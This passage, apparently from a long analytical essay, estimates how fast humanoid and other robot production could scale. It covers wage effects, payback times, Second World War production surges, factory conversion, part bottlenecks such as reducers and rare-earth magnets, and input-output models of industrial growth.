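A robot earns $260,000 a year only while employers still pay $30 an hour for the work. The first thousand robots would hardly affect that wage, but it would fall as the number of robots grew to a billion.

A textbook model gives a rough size for the effect. It assumes that all kinds of labour grow together and receive 60% of income, while the stock of buildings and other machines stays fixed. The hourly wage is then proportional to *L*<sup>−0.4</sup>, where *L* is total labour. Doubling *L* cuts a $30 wage to about $23. With ten times as much labour, the wage is $12 and the payback time in Binder's case rises from 6 weeks to 15. If two billion people do physical work, doubling physical labour would take about 460 million robots working around the clock at human speed, and a tenfold increase would take about 4 billion. Wages would fall less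 if people and robots also built more workplaces, but they would fall further in trades where robots were concentrated.

Competition between robot owners would push earnings down further. As long as an hour of robot work sells for more than it costs, somebody can profit by adding another robot. On Todd's figures, excluding computing, the price could fall to about 80 cents an hour. At that price, a robot would take its entire three-year life to pay for itself, and people doing the same job would have to compete with 80-cent labour. An Economist editorial, summarised in Digi24's *„Vor avea un impact economic uluitor*, argues that companies would then choose factory locations based much less on wages and more on the cost of land and energy.

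Payback times of a few weeks therefore apply only to the early years. They would make investors eager to fund robot factories at the start, but they don't show how long that eagerness would last.

### How many robots people would buy

Todd thinks demand could eventually grow from a billion robots a year to 10 billion. If each robot lasted three years, the larger figure would mean 30 billion robots at work, or nearly four for each person alive. He expects most of them to work in mines, factories and construction.

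His figure of a billion is based on the billions of people who do physical jobs, but most of them earn far less than $30 an hour. Replacing a worker who earns $2 an hour saves at most $17,500 a year, even if the robot works nonstop, so a $30,000 robot would take at least 20 months to pay for itself before any running costs. If computing cost $10 an hour, it would never pay for itself. A $10,000 robot that costs 80 cents an hour, including wear, would still be worth buying if computing were cheap. Mass demand in poorer countries therefore depends as much on cheap computing as on cheap robot bodies.

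Infobae's *Los robots tendrán un impacto económico asombroso* (2026), a Spanish version of the same editorial, predicts that the robot revolution will begin in homes and cites expert estimates that the first million humanoids will reach American homes in 5 to 15 years. But a household might have only two hours of work a day for a robot. At $20 an hour, that work is worth $14,600 a year, so a $30,000 robot would take about two years to pay for itself.

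Cheap labour does not always make the final product cheap. Austin Vernon calculates in *Rapid Construction Techniques* that robot labour could fall to a few dollars an hour. Construction is about 60% of the price of a new American home and labour is half of that, so cutting labour costs by 80% would make the home only about a quarter cheaper. Demand for construction robots would then depend on how many homes people wanted at that price, or at a lower one if robots also made materials and transport cheaper.

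All of these figures are for robots that can replace a person. Todd thinks early robots will probably be "janky", and that demand for them will be lower. How much lower depends on what happens when they fail. *Physical AI* recommends dividing total cost, including failed attempts and human support, by the number of tasks completed. If an attempt costs *a*, a failure costs *f* to put right, and the robot succeeds with probability *p*, each completed task costs

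[*a* + (1 − *p*)*f*] / *p*.

Suppose a person does a task for 50 cents, a robot costs 10 cents per attempt, and each failure takes $1 of somebody's time to clean up and leaves the task still to be done. The robot saves money if it succeeds more than 73% of the time. Making the robot free would lower this threshold only to 67%, because most of the expense is the cleanup. If failures cost nothing to clean up, the robot saves money at any success rate above 20%. Cheap, clumsy robots therefore suit jobs where they can try again. A robot vacuum cleaner that misses a patch of floor can return to it the next day, but few people would buy a robot that drops one plate in five, however cheap it was.

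Much of the current demand for humanoid robots comes from efforts to make them more capable. The Economist's *China will struggle to make money from humanoid robots* reports that up to 70% of the humanoids made in China in the first half of 2026, around 13,000 machines, may have gone to centres where people train them. About four-fifths of these centres have state backing. At one centre, eight hours of pouring coffee in a café exercise yielded only three hours of useful data. The Economist thinks a commercial market is unlikely to emerge this decade. An academic quoted in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) sees a shift towards genuine commercial use. But according to The Standard's *Unitree's quarterly revenue surges 70pc in test for China's robotics sector*, Chinese regulators are asking whether revenue from state-backed projects reflects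 real demand.

These purchases could end as soon as officials lose patience. While they last, they pay for factories and suppliers that private customers would not yet support. Morgan Stanley expects China to produce about 450,000 humanoids a year by 2030, 28 times the world's output in 2025. If capable AI arrived then, manufacturers would start with annual output about five doublings above the 2025 level, even if most of the robots they had already sold were of little use.

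## Wartime production surges as precedents

If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, orders for them would far exceed what factories could make. Governments have faced similar jumps in demand during wars. Denain and Rivière collected six such cases and compared how fast production grew before and after each jump. In the table, a multiplier of 1.25 means output grew 25% a year. The last column divides the second multiplier by the first.

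| Case | Yearly multiplier before | Yearly multiplier after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US and EU artillery shells for Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Drones flown by on-board camera, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |

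Denain and Rivière use an acceleration of 1.4 to 2.2, which they say comes from the most comparable cases. That range covers the first four rows and leaves out rubber and drones.

### From wartime growth to robot numbers

They then assume that a robot boom would speed up growth by the same factor. If production grew *m*-fold a year before the shock, and the shock multiplies that by *a*, then

doubling time in months = 12 ln 2 / ln(*ma*).

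Production of four-legged robots reached about 81,000 in 2025 and had been doubling every ten months, so its annual growth factor was *m* = 2<sup>12/10</sup> ≈ 2.3. An acceleration of 1.4 raises *m* to 3.2, or a doubling every seven months, and an acceleration of 2.2 raises it to 5.1, or a doubling every five months. Production of industrial arms has been doubling only every eight years, and the same accelerations shorten that to between 10 and 20 months.

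For humanoids, Denain and Rivière suppose that the shock comes at the end of 2027. They expect production to have reached about 200,000 a year by then and to be doubling every nine months, which is 2.5-fold a year. Three years of accelerated growth would give

200,000 × (2.52 × 1.4)³ ≈ 9 million and 200,000 × (2.52 × 2.2)³ ≈ 34 million,

which they round to 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

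Much of this growth comes from the assumed trend and would happen without any shock. At 2.5-fold growth a year, 200,000 would become 3.2 million in three years. If humanoid production were doubling only every two years when the shock came, the same method would give 1.6 to 6 million.

The upper estimate also requires production to grow 5.5-fold a year for three years, faster than in any of the six cases. On a more cautious reading, robot production would grow only as fast as production of the wartime goods did. It would then rise from 200,000 a year to 1.4 million at the growth rate of Soviet tanks, 4.4 million at the rate Denain and Rivière give for American fighters, and 18 million at the rate of American tanks.

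### Aircraft and rubber year by year

These surges were uneven, which averages don't show. In the table below, the fighter numbers come from *Aircraft and Equipment*, a set of official US Army Air Forces statistics, and the figures for the main synthetic rubber come from the Polymer Science Learning Center (PSLC). ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) gives the same rubber output for 1945.

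| Year | US fighters | Multiple of previous year | Synthetic rubber (tons) | Multiple of previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 1,689 | | | |
| 1941 | 4,421 | 2.6 | | |
| 1942 | 10,780 | 2.4 | 3,721 | |
| 1943 | 24,005 | 2.2 | 182,259 | 49 |
| 1944 | 38,895 | 1.6 | 670,268 | 3.7 |
| 1945 | | | 756,042 | 1.1 |

Fighter production never grew 2.8-fold from one calendar year to the next in this period, and from 1940 to 1944 it grew 2.2-fold a year on average. Denain and Rivière may have started from an earlier year. Using the lower average reduces the acceleration over their pre-war figure from 2.2 to about 1.75, and the upper estimate for humanoids from 34 million to 17 million.

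The result also depends on the date chosen for the start of the shock. Before Pearl Harbor, American fighter production was already growing 2.6-fold a year, so dating the shock to December 1941 would show no acceleration.

Growth in American aircraft production slowed every year, partly because demand weakened. According to *World War II*, an account of the industry, manufacturers were building more planes than the forces could use by the spring of 1944, and production began to fall. That surplus cannot explain the slower growth of 1942 and 1943. Aircraft counts also understate the later expansion. Total military aircraft output rose only 12% in 1944, but manufacturers built 59% more heavy bombers and far fewer trainers. Robot counts could similarly understate growth if manufacturers moved from simple machines to more capable ones.

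Synthetic rubber shows how long a new industry can take to start. In *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine* (2025), the economic historian Alexander Field dates the first talks between Standard Oil and military planners to January 1939. The main difficulty was butadiene, a gas that made up about three-quarters of the rubber and that nobody produced commercially. Jesse Jones, who controlled the government's lending, thought large plants were a waste of money and cancelled the programme in February 1941. Work had not begun on any butadiene plant when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December, and the first one opened 14 months later.

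The 49-fold leap in 1943 came from new plants starting up, so it is weak evidence of how fast an established industry can grow. The plants that made butadiene from alcohol started sooner and ran above their rated capacity, while most of those that used petroleum fell short. By June 1944 alcohol had supplied three-quarters of the butadiene, although the original plan relied entirely on petroleum. Alcohol had an advantage because whiskey distillers could switch much of their existing capacity to making it.

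Once butadiene was plentiful, other shortages held production back. Blends of synthetic and natural rubber took longer to mill, and milling capacity limited the output of finished goods from January to August 1944. Labour then ran short, followed by carbon black, a filler. A government committee had predicted the milling problem in 1942, but only by examining how factories made rubber goods. Likewise, nobody can tell from past growth rates which robot part would run out first.

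### Which cases to leave out

There are good reasons to leave rubber out of the multiplier method. Its acceleration of 4.7 would give more than 300 million humanoids a year after three years. The factor is so large because it compares the industry when it barely existed with the same industry when its plants had just opened. Artillery shells also start from a multiplier of about 1.0, but their makers expanded an existing industry. The years of delay before the first butadiene plant are still relevant to robots, because investors might hesitate until they are sure the new machines work.

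The drone multiplier of 1.32 looks too low for a wartime surge. Denain and Rivière write that production of military drones for Ukraine grew from small workshops to more than 2 million a year, which a multiplier of 1.32 cannot describe. The figure is close to the 1.29 implied by their trend for drones of all kinds, so it may reflect a much larger market in which military drones were a small part. Omitting it is reasonable, but a correct figure, which would probably be much higher, would be valuable because drones are the only robots in the table.

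The remaining four cases are all surges that governments paid for. Denain and Rivière note that this could make the range too high or too low for robots. A wartime government can redirect whole industries, but a machine that could replace much of the world's manual labour would be worth far more than any of these goods. Governments also helped rivals cooperate. PSLC reports that Standard Oil and four rubber companies shared patents and trade secrets, which competing robot makers would be reluctant to do.

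### Converting car plants

Todd starts from the size of the car industry instead of from growth rates. Carmakers produce about 90 million cars a year. At 1,500 kg each, that is 135 billion kg. If a robot weighs 80 kg and half of the capacity survives the conversion, the same industry could make

0.5 × 135 billion / 80 ≈ 840 million robots a year.

Todd rounds this to a billion robots a year and thinks reaching that level might take less than five years, citing the American car companies that switched to making planes and tanks in World War II. Starting from 10,000 robots a year, output would have to grow almost tenfold every year to get there in five years.

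Weight is a poor measure of the work needed to build a robot, as several readers of Todd's post objected. He calculates that the capacity that now makes one car would make nine robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that each humanoid needs 20 to 40 reducers, the gear units in the joints, so those nine robots would need roughly 190 to 375. One reader suggested that a kilogram of humanoid might take twice as much processing as a kilogram of car, because many parts are finer. Todd agreed that he should have included this factor, but added that many robots would weigh less than 100 kg and that some would not be humanoid.

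People would also still want cars, and building fewer would raise their price. Todd replied that converting half the plants would still produce half a billion robots. Both corrections together reduce his estimate from 840 million robots a year to 210 million.

Estimating from floor space gives a lower figure still. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory makes about as many robots per square foot as a car factory makes cars, so converting every car plant in the world would yield about 80 million robots a year. Their estimate relies on one company's production target, which they reduced by 40%, and compact production lines might make more robots per square foot. But 80 million is a tenth of Todd's figure, even if no plants keep making cars. A reader of Todd's newsletter doubted that the factory was the right thing to measure, since the flow of materials is usually the bottleneck.

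Wartime conversion was also harder than one would guess from the output totals. In *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*, Field (2023) explains that American mass production relied on single-purpose machine tools. To change products, companies shut the plant, scrapped the old tools and installed new ones, and output fell to very low levels during the changeover. Workers and managers then had to learn to make the new product. Field finds that manufacturing productivity fell sharply between 1941 and 1945 despite what they learned.

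Ford built a plant at Willow Run, Michigan, to make bombers. It delivered 24 aircraft in 1942, 1,291 in 1943 and 3,991 in 1944, so even an experienced carmaker with a new factory and guaranteed orders needed about two years to reach high volume. Car companies could supply robot makers with buildings, staff and suppliers, but these alone would not be enough to produce a billion robots in five years.

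### A billion robots a year within a year

The fastest estimate comes from a commenter on Todd's post, who offers two "wild guesses". In the first, people run a wartime effort to build humanoids, and annual production grows tenfold each year, from 10,000 to a billion in five years. In the second, superintelligence directs the work at every level, governments waive their rules, and annual production reaches a billion within about a year.

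The first guess is much faster than its wartime precedent supports. The commenter recalls that production of combat aircraft grew tenfold in one or two years and then roughly doubled each year. Official figures are a little lower, with fighter production rising 6.4-fold between 1940 and 1942. If humanoid production grew tenfold a year for two years and then doubled annually, it would reach a million after two years and a billion after twelve. Todd also notes that wartime industry did not sustain tenfold growth for five years, though he expects early profit margins of 90–99% to give robot makers a very strong incentive.

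The second guess adds a speed-up from better management. The commenter imagines a superintelligence that studies two decades of data from companies such as Tesla, Ford and Boston Dynamics. Within a week it produces a plan for refitting factories to make a million robots a year, and people and machines carry it out in six months. To support this, the commenter notes that Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX seems to work about five times as fast as its rival Blue Origin. The commenter argues that a superintelligence should be at least as far ahead of Musk as he is of a typical competitor, so five years might shrink to one.

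The comparison does answer the common objection that physical work imposes unavoidable delays. Both companies have to build test stands and wait for parts, so if one is five times faster, much of the other's delay must come from poor decisions. But the comparison measures only how far a slower company lags behind the leader, not how much faster the leader could go.

Suppose that a fraction *q* of the leader's time goes on steps that better decisions cannot shorten, such as waiting for concrete to harden or for an endurance test to finish. Better decisions can then speed up the work by at most a factor of 1/*q*. A fivefold speed-up requires *q* to be 20% or less, so in a five-year programme these steps could take at most one year. If each tenfold increase in output needed one six-month round of construction, five rounds would take two and a half years.

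Synthetic rubber production gives a rough measure of how much time better decisions could have saved. The first butadiene plant opened 49 months after the first talks, and 35 of those months had passed before the attack on Pearl Harbor ended the debate. A planner who had foreseen the attack and had the power to act could have opened the plant about three and a half times as fast. Most of that gain would have come from starting earlier, which a company can do only once. Shortening the remaining 14 months would have required faster construction.

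AI could help there too. It might have chosen alcohol over petroleum from the start, and if it coaches human workers, as Forethought expects, it could reduce the productivity loss that Field describes. Todd guesses that superintelligence could make the expansion 2 to 10 times faster than anything in history, which would shorten the 12-year path based on aircraft to between about one and six years. Reaching a billion robots a year within one year is therefore just beyond the fast end of his range, unless production has already grown well past 10,000 a year before superintelligence arrives. Even starting from the 450,000 a year that Morgan Stanley expects in China by 2030, output would have to double every 33 days. Denain and Rivière do not try to estimate the effect of AI direction, and wartime records cannot provide an estimate because people managed every surge.

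## Factories and parts: how many robots the supply chain could build

Denain and Rivière made a second estimate of robot production from the supply side, based on how long factories take to build and which parts would run out first. It is lower than the 10 to 30 million humanoids a year they estimate from wartime precedents.

### Current production

Their starting point is production in 2025:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
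|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The figures for established types of robot agree well with those of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* puts new industrial robots in 2025 at just over 600,000 and forecasts 806,000 for 2029. At that rate, the annual number would take more than nine years to double.

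Humanoids are harder to count. The IFR counted about 7,000 sold in 2025, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), but that count included only robots taller than 140 cm intended for commercial and professional use. Unitree alone built about 6,500 humanoids that year, many of them its G1 model, which is about 130 cm tall.

Counts of humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 differ by a factor of two. The research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 worldwide (WAM (2026), *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*). Its competitor Counterpoint counted over 22,000 (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*), and IDC counted nearly 25,000 (Koetsier (2026), *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*). The head of a Chinese industry body claimed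 more than 40,000 for China alone (廖 (2026), *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*).

The three research firms agree more closely on growth. Their figures imply that shipments doubled every five to six and a half months over the preceding year. Counterpoint counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000. Doubling every six months from the previous year's total of 16,000 would give 64,000, so the trend has nearly held so far.

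Denain and Rivière still trust this trend less than the one for quadrupeds, because so few humanoids do productive work, while customers buy quadrupeds for inspection, security and surveillance. But humanoid makers have invested little in automated production lines, so they have easy improvements left to make.

Recent sales support the doubts. Counterpoint attributes most of the growth in the third quarter to theme parks, shops and other public venues, while factories and warehouses are still running trials. Carmakers have single- or double-digit numbers of humanoids in their plants, an IFR official says in The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Theme parks need a limited number of robot guides, so this kind of demand could be met long before production reaches a million a year.

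Chinese companies make nearly all of these robots. AgiBot shipped about 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and built its 20,000th robot in September. Unitree shipped over 5,500 in 2025, according to PR Newswire's *Unitree Ranks No.1 Globally in Humanoid Robot Shipments*, and over 7,000 in the first half of 2026. By August it had built about 18,000 two-legged humanoids in total (Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026)). Counterpoint's market shares imply that UBTech shipped about 3,200 in the third quarter. UBTech has raised its forecast for 2026 shipments of its Walker S factory robots to 5,000.

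American companies have announced much larger numbers than they have built. The plans below come from IEEE Spectrum.

| Company | Plan | Output so far |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 5,000 in 2025 and at least 50,000 in 2026 | First production-quality robots in October 2026, number undisclosed |
| Agility Robotics | A factory able to make over 10,000 a year | Roughly 150 to 500 a year |
| Figure | A "path" to 100,000 by 2029 | About 350 of its latest model delivered, by its own count |

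Bank of America's forecast was more accurate than the manufacturers' forecasts. It predicted that 18,000 humanoids would ship worldwide in 2025, close to the 16,000 that Denain and Rivière estimate were shipped.

### Building and converting factories

If demand suddenly rose, existing plants could add shifts, but output could not rise far above its current trend until new plants opened. Putting up the building is easier than what follows, when engineers have to install and test precision equipment, work out the production process and train the staff.

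Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in 8 months. Denain and Rivière take 6 to 9 months as the best case for a new plant in China, where 10 to 12 months is more usual. In most Western countries, a new plant takes two years or more, but converting an existing car plant takes 6 to 10 months. Ford, for example, took 8 to 10 months to convert a 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville to electric vehicles.

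Tesla is converting a car line in Fremont, California, to make its humanoid robot, Optimus. The last Model S and Model X cars left the line in early May 2026, according to Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026). Tesla cleared the old equipment in 46 days (Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves*) and announced on 21 October that it had begun making Optimus there. The changeover took about five and a half months, slightly less than the range for American conversions.

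A working line is still far from high volume. Elon Musk wants 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). Even on that schedule, reaching that rate would take more than twice as long as the conversion did. He expects slow growth at first because the hands are still hard to make and other parts need to last longer. Tesla says no supply chain for humanoids existed when it began. Its first 10,000 to 20,000 robots will practise tasks to produce training data, so early output will add little to the supply of labour.

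The floor space needed for mass production follows from a simple calculation. Agility's factory covers 70,000 square feet and has a target of 10,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière assume that it will reach 60% of its target:

0.6 × 10,000 / 70,000 ≈ 0.09 robots per square foot per year.

At that density, making 10 million humanoids a year requires

10 million / 0.09 ≈ 110 million square feet,

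or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would take about 40,000 workers, at 2,000 per plant.

Agility's current output is between 0.002 and 0.007 robots per square foot, 12 to 40 times less than this calculation assumes. Tesla, by contrast, plans for more output per square foot than the calculation assumes. It says the single Optimus factory it is building in Texas will be able to make 10 million robots a year, according to iProfesional's *Musk quiere 20.000 robots Optimus por semana*. If that output would take closer to 20 plants of that size, Tesla is counting on an extraordinarily compact production line or on one it may never build.

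Estimates of factory staff are just as uncertain. Based on battery and car factories, Denain and Rivière estimate that the 20 plants would need 40,000 to 120,000 workers. Agility plans to employ 500 people in its 70,000-square-foot factory. At that ratio of workers to floor space, the 20 plants would need almost 800,000, although large plants should need fewer people per robot. Even that many workers would not be a serious obstacle for a country with a manufacturing workforce as large as China's, and most of the jobs require little advanced skill.

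### Reducers

The part most likely to run short is the reducer, the set of gears between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but produce little torque, or turning force. A reducer with ratio *N* divides the speed by *N* and multiplies the torque by almost the same number:

output speed = input speed / *N*, output torque = *η* × *N* × input torque,

where *η* is the share of the power that friction leaves over. For example, a motor might turn 3,000 times a minute with a torque of 2 newton-metres. With a ratio of 50 and 10% lost to friction, the joint turns once a second with a torque of 90 newton-metres, enough to lift a heavy limb.

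The gears have to fit very closely, because the longer the arm, the farther any looseness lets the hand move. Half a degree of play at the shoulder lets a hand 70 cm away move by 6 mm, which is too much for fitting parts together.

Humanoids use three main types. Planetary reducers carry heavy loads in places such as the thighs, cycloidal reducers are common in elbows, and compact strain wave gears fit into wrists and fingers. If the world makes *S* units of a part each year and a robot needs *n* of them, the part allows at most *S*/*n* robots. For reducers, Denain and Rivière's figures give:

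- planetary: 3 million / 6 = 500,000 humanoids a year
- cycloidal: 2 million / 4 = 500,000
- strain wave: 12 million / 12 = 1 million

The lowest of these sets the limit, so current supply would allow about 500,000 humanoids a year, roughly 30 times production in 2025.

That figure assumes that all the reducers go into humanoids, but industrial arms use them too. If a typical arm contained three cycloidal reducers, the 570,000 arms made in 2025 would have taken 1.7 million of the 2 million available, leaving enough for only about 70,000 humanoids of this design.

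Quadrupeds compete for planetary reducers, of which each needs about four. Before any shock, Denain and Rivière expect yearly production to reach 200,000 humanoids and 500,000 quadrupeds by the end of 2027. Together these would need

200,000 × 6 + 500,000 × 4 = 3.2 million

planetary reducers, slightly more than the world now makes. Suppliers therefore have to expand even if robots do not suddenly become more capable.

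Reducer makers can probably expand production quickly. Reducers need micrometre accuracy, a thousand times coarser than the nanometre accuracy of chipmaking, and can be made without clean rooms. Chinese companies are expanding quickly and accept lower profits than the established Japanese ones. They are also close to the robot makers they supply, which makes it easier to test and change designs. Current plans suggest that output will at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030. Denain and Rivière think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible after a demand shock, which would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

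If most of that increase came in the three years after the shock, reducer output would have to grow 2.2- to 3.1-fold a year. American tank production grew faster than that in the Second World War, so the upper end is conceivable, but reaching it would take years of sustained orders.

### The next shortages

If the supply of reducers grew, other parts would soon limit production. The middle column below shows how many humanoids the current world supply of each part would allow if robot makers bought all of it. The last column shows how much supply would have to grow to build 10 million humanoids a year.

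| Part | Humanoids a year | Growth needed |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary and cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 20-fold |
| Strain wave gears | 1 million | 10-fold |
| Torque sensors, which measure the force at a joint | 1.25 million | 8-fold |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure its angle | 1.25 million | 8-fold |
| Planetary roller screws, which turn rotation into a strong straight push | 1.5 million | 7-fold |
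| Ball screws and lead screws, which do the same in other designs | 2.5 million | 4-fold |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 2.7-fold |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 2.2-fold |

These limits are less certain than those for reducers because public data on servo motors, sensors and screws are scarce, and Denain and Rivière think the true supply is probably higher. Still, several industries would have to expand severalfold at about the same time, and a shortage in any one of them would leave the others with unsold parts. Suppliers of cameras, bearings and wiring would not need to expand like this. A million humanoids, for example, would use less than 0.1% of the world's cameras.

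These estimates are all for a cheap to mid-range humanoid without very dexterous hands. Denain and Rivière put Tesla's current design at about 50 actuators, or powered joints, per hand. If each one needed its own small strain wave gear, a robot would use 112 of them instead of 12, and current supply would cover only about 107,000 robots a year. Designers can use other mechanisms in fingers, so this is close to a worst case. But the gears in fingers are much smaller than those in other joints, and existing suppliers may not have the machines to make them.

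Production of dexterous hands is still small. AgiLink, an AgiBot spin-off, had made just over 15,000 by the autumn of 2026, according to City News Service's *Shanghai's AgiBot Claims Over 43 Percent Global Market Share*, enough for about 7,500 two-handed robots. The first large wave of robots could work in warehouses and light manufacturing with simple grippers, but later robots that do repairs or assemble small parts would need dexterous hands.

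### Magnets, batteries and chips

World totals for parts are useful only if the parts can cross borders. Most robot motors contain permanent magnets made with neodymium, a rare-earth metal, and China makes roughly nine-tenths of these magnets. In April 2025 its government began requiring export licences for several rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Musk told investors that month that the restrictions were affecting Tesla's Optimus robot.

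Robot makers could probably get enough magnets. If a humanoid used 3 kg of them, 10 million humanoids would need 30,000 tonnes, perhaps a tenth of current world production. The danger is relying on a single country for supply. Magnet plants elsewhere would take years to build, and a robot maker that lost its supply would have to redesign its motors.

American humanoids depend on China for other parts as well. Teslarati reports that in September Tesla approved the Chinese companies Tuopu, Joyson and Sanhua to mass-produce components for Optimus. Unitree relies far less on foreign suppliers. Analysts cited in *China Takes 97% of H1 Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, say that 90% of Unitree's supply chain is domestic, though they had little reason to look for weaknesses.

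China also makes most of the world's lithium-ion batteries, but robots would need very little of that capacity. If each humanoid had a 2 kWh battery, 10 million would need 20 million kWh, or 1% of the 2 billion kWh the battery industry makes in a year. Tesla says a lack of batteries is limiting its vehicle production, but a million of these robots would use only as much battery capacity as about 27,000 cars with 75 kWh each, roughly five days of Tesla's recent deliveries.

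Chinese humanoid makers depend on the United States for onboard processors. The American company Nvidia dominates the market for the graphics chips that run humanoids' AI, and it supplies the Chinese makers AgiBot, Unitree and UBTech as well as the American maker Figure, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：英伟达引领人形机器人 AI 加速器市场*. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and tighter rules could cover the chips used in robots. Chinese makers have some alternatives. The carmaker Xpeng designs its own chips, and the start-up D-Robotics supplies the humanoid maker Leju.

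The quantity needed should not by itself make these chips scarce, since phone makers buy more than a billion processors a year. Data-centre chips would be harder to get, because robots that run their AI remotely would compete for them with every other user of AI. At Binder's estimate of one eight-chip server for every 30 robots, 10 million robots would need 2.7 million data-centre chips.

A trade conflict would therefore hurt both sides, but probably not equally. China could use less capable chips and keep building robot bodies, while American companies would need new suppliers for magnets and many mechanical parts, in countries where factories take two years or more to build. Denain and Rivière's ceilings are based on the whole world's combined supply, so a conflict would lower them.

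### Three years after a demand shock

Denain and Rivière ask how many robots industry could be making per year by the end of 2030, assuming the same shock at the end of 2027 that they used with the wartime multipliers. Companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, leaving about two years for rapid growth in humanoid and quadruped production. Drone production could increase sooner because it depends less on purpose-built plants.

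| | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Would need much to go well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | Over 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The lowest range for humanoids, "clearly achievable", is surprisingly cautious. Without the shock, the existing trend would lead to 3.2 million, and the planned expansion of reducer plants would support 1.5 to 3 million. The lowest range is therefore roughly what would happen anyway, and the shock matters only for the higher ranges.

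The humanoids and quadrupeds in these estimates would also compete for the same parts. Making 5 million humanoids and 8 million quadrupeds would take 62 million planetary reducers a year, 21 times current output. Making 10 million humanoids and 15 million quadrupeds, the top of both plausible ranges, would take 120 million, or 40 times current output. That exceeds the 30-fold increase at the upper end of the estimated range for expansion. If buyers wanted both kinds of robot, production of at least one would probably fall short, unless designers found substitutes for the reducers.

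Even 10 million humanoids a year would leave robots far from ubiquitous. If production grew at a steady rate from 200,000 a year to 10 million over the three years, industry would have built about 7.5 million. Working around the clock at human speed, those robots would do the work of about 22 million people, or about 1% of the roughly two billion who do physical jobs.

These estimates leave out robots that help build robots and AI that directs the work, either of which could speed up production.

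Robots would save more time in construction and at the parts suppliers than in assembly, but few would be available for that work until the first new plants were running. Staff are not the main constraint on assembly. Even if the 20 plants needed 800,000 people, about 270,000 robots could do their work, which is ten days' output at 10 million a year. The plants would still be short of reducers and sensors.

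AI could help sooner by directing production, which it can do without robots. It could shorten the testing of new production lines or redesign robots to avoid scarce parts. For example, replacing legs with a wheeled base would remove the need for the legs' planetary reducers, but the supply of cycloidal reducers for the arms would still limit output to 500,000 robots a year until those joints were redesigned too. Making more reducers would require building more gear-cutting and gear-grinding machines first.

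## Input-output models of an economy that builds its own workers

Gear-cutting machines need steel, motors and gears of their own, so in the long run robot production can grow only as fast as industry can make more of everything it uses. The Forethought note by Davidson and Hadshar estimates that speed with a single division. In 2022 American manufacturers held about $5.4 trillion of physical capital, such as factories and machines, and added about $2.6 trillion of value. If all of that value took the form of new factories and machines, duplicating the existing ones would take

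5.4 / 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years.

The note gives both figures in billions, which cannot be right. Manufacturers spent $314.3 billion on buildings and equipment in 2022 alone, according to the US Census Bureau's *2022 ACES Summary*. Construction companies held $458 billion of fixed assets that year, according to Bureau of Economic Analysis data in CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*. FRED's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* (2025), which uses data from the same bureau, puts the total for private business at $33.7 trillion. If manufacturing's figure is $5.4 trillion, its share would be 16%, which is plausible. A table in the note also divides value added by capital instead of the reverse, though the worked example below it is correct.

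Davidson and Hadshar shorten the two years to about one year or less, mainly because they expect AI management to make factories two to four times as productive. They also assume that the gains from running factories day and night would outweigh the cost of robot labour.

Their division leaves out compounding, since the first new factories would start producing long before the two years ended. With continuous reinvestment, capital grows at 2.6/5.4 ≈ 0.48 a year and doubles in 1.4 years. If 8% of the capital wears out each year, growth falls to 0.40 and doubling takes 1.7 years.

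The larger gap is that manufacturers buy ore, electricity and buildings from other industries, which would also have to grow. Including those industries requires knowing what every industry needs from every other.

### From input-output tables to a growth rate

An input-output table records what each industry buys from other industries to make its product. Its column for aircraft, for example, lists how much aluminium, machining and electricity aircraft makers buy for each dollar of aircraft they produce. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and Binder notes that he came within a couple of percentage points.

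The American government surveys businesses every five years to build these tables, and the latest set covers 2017. *The AI Industrial Explosion* combines that set's data on 398 industries with data on the buildings and equipment each industry holds. Binder adds public roads, water systems and power companies, which private industry depends on.

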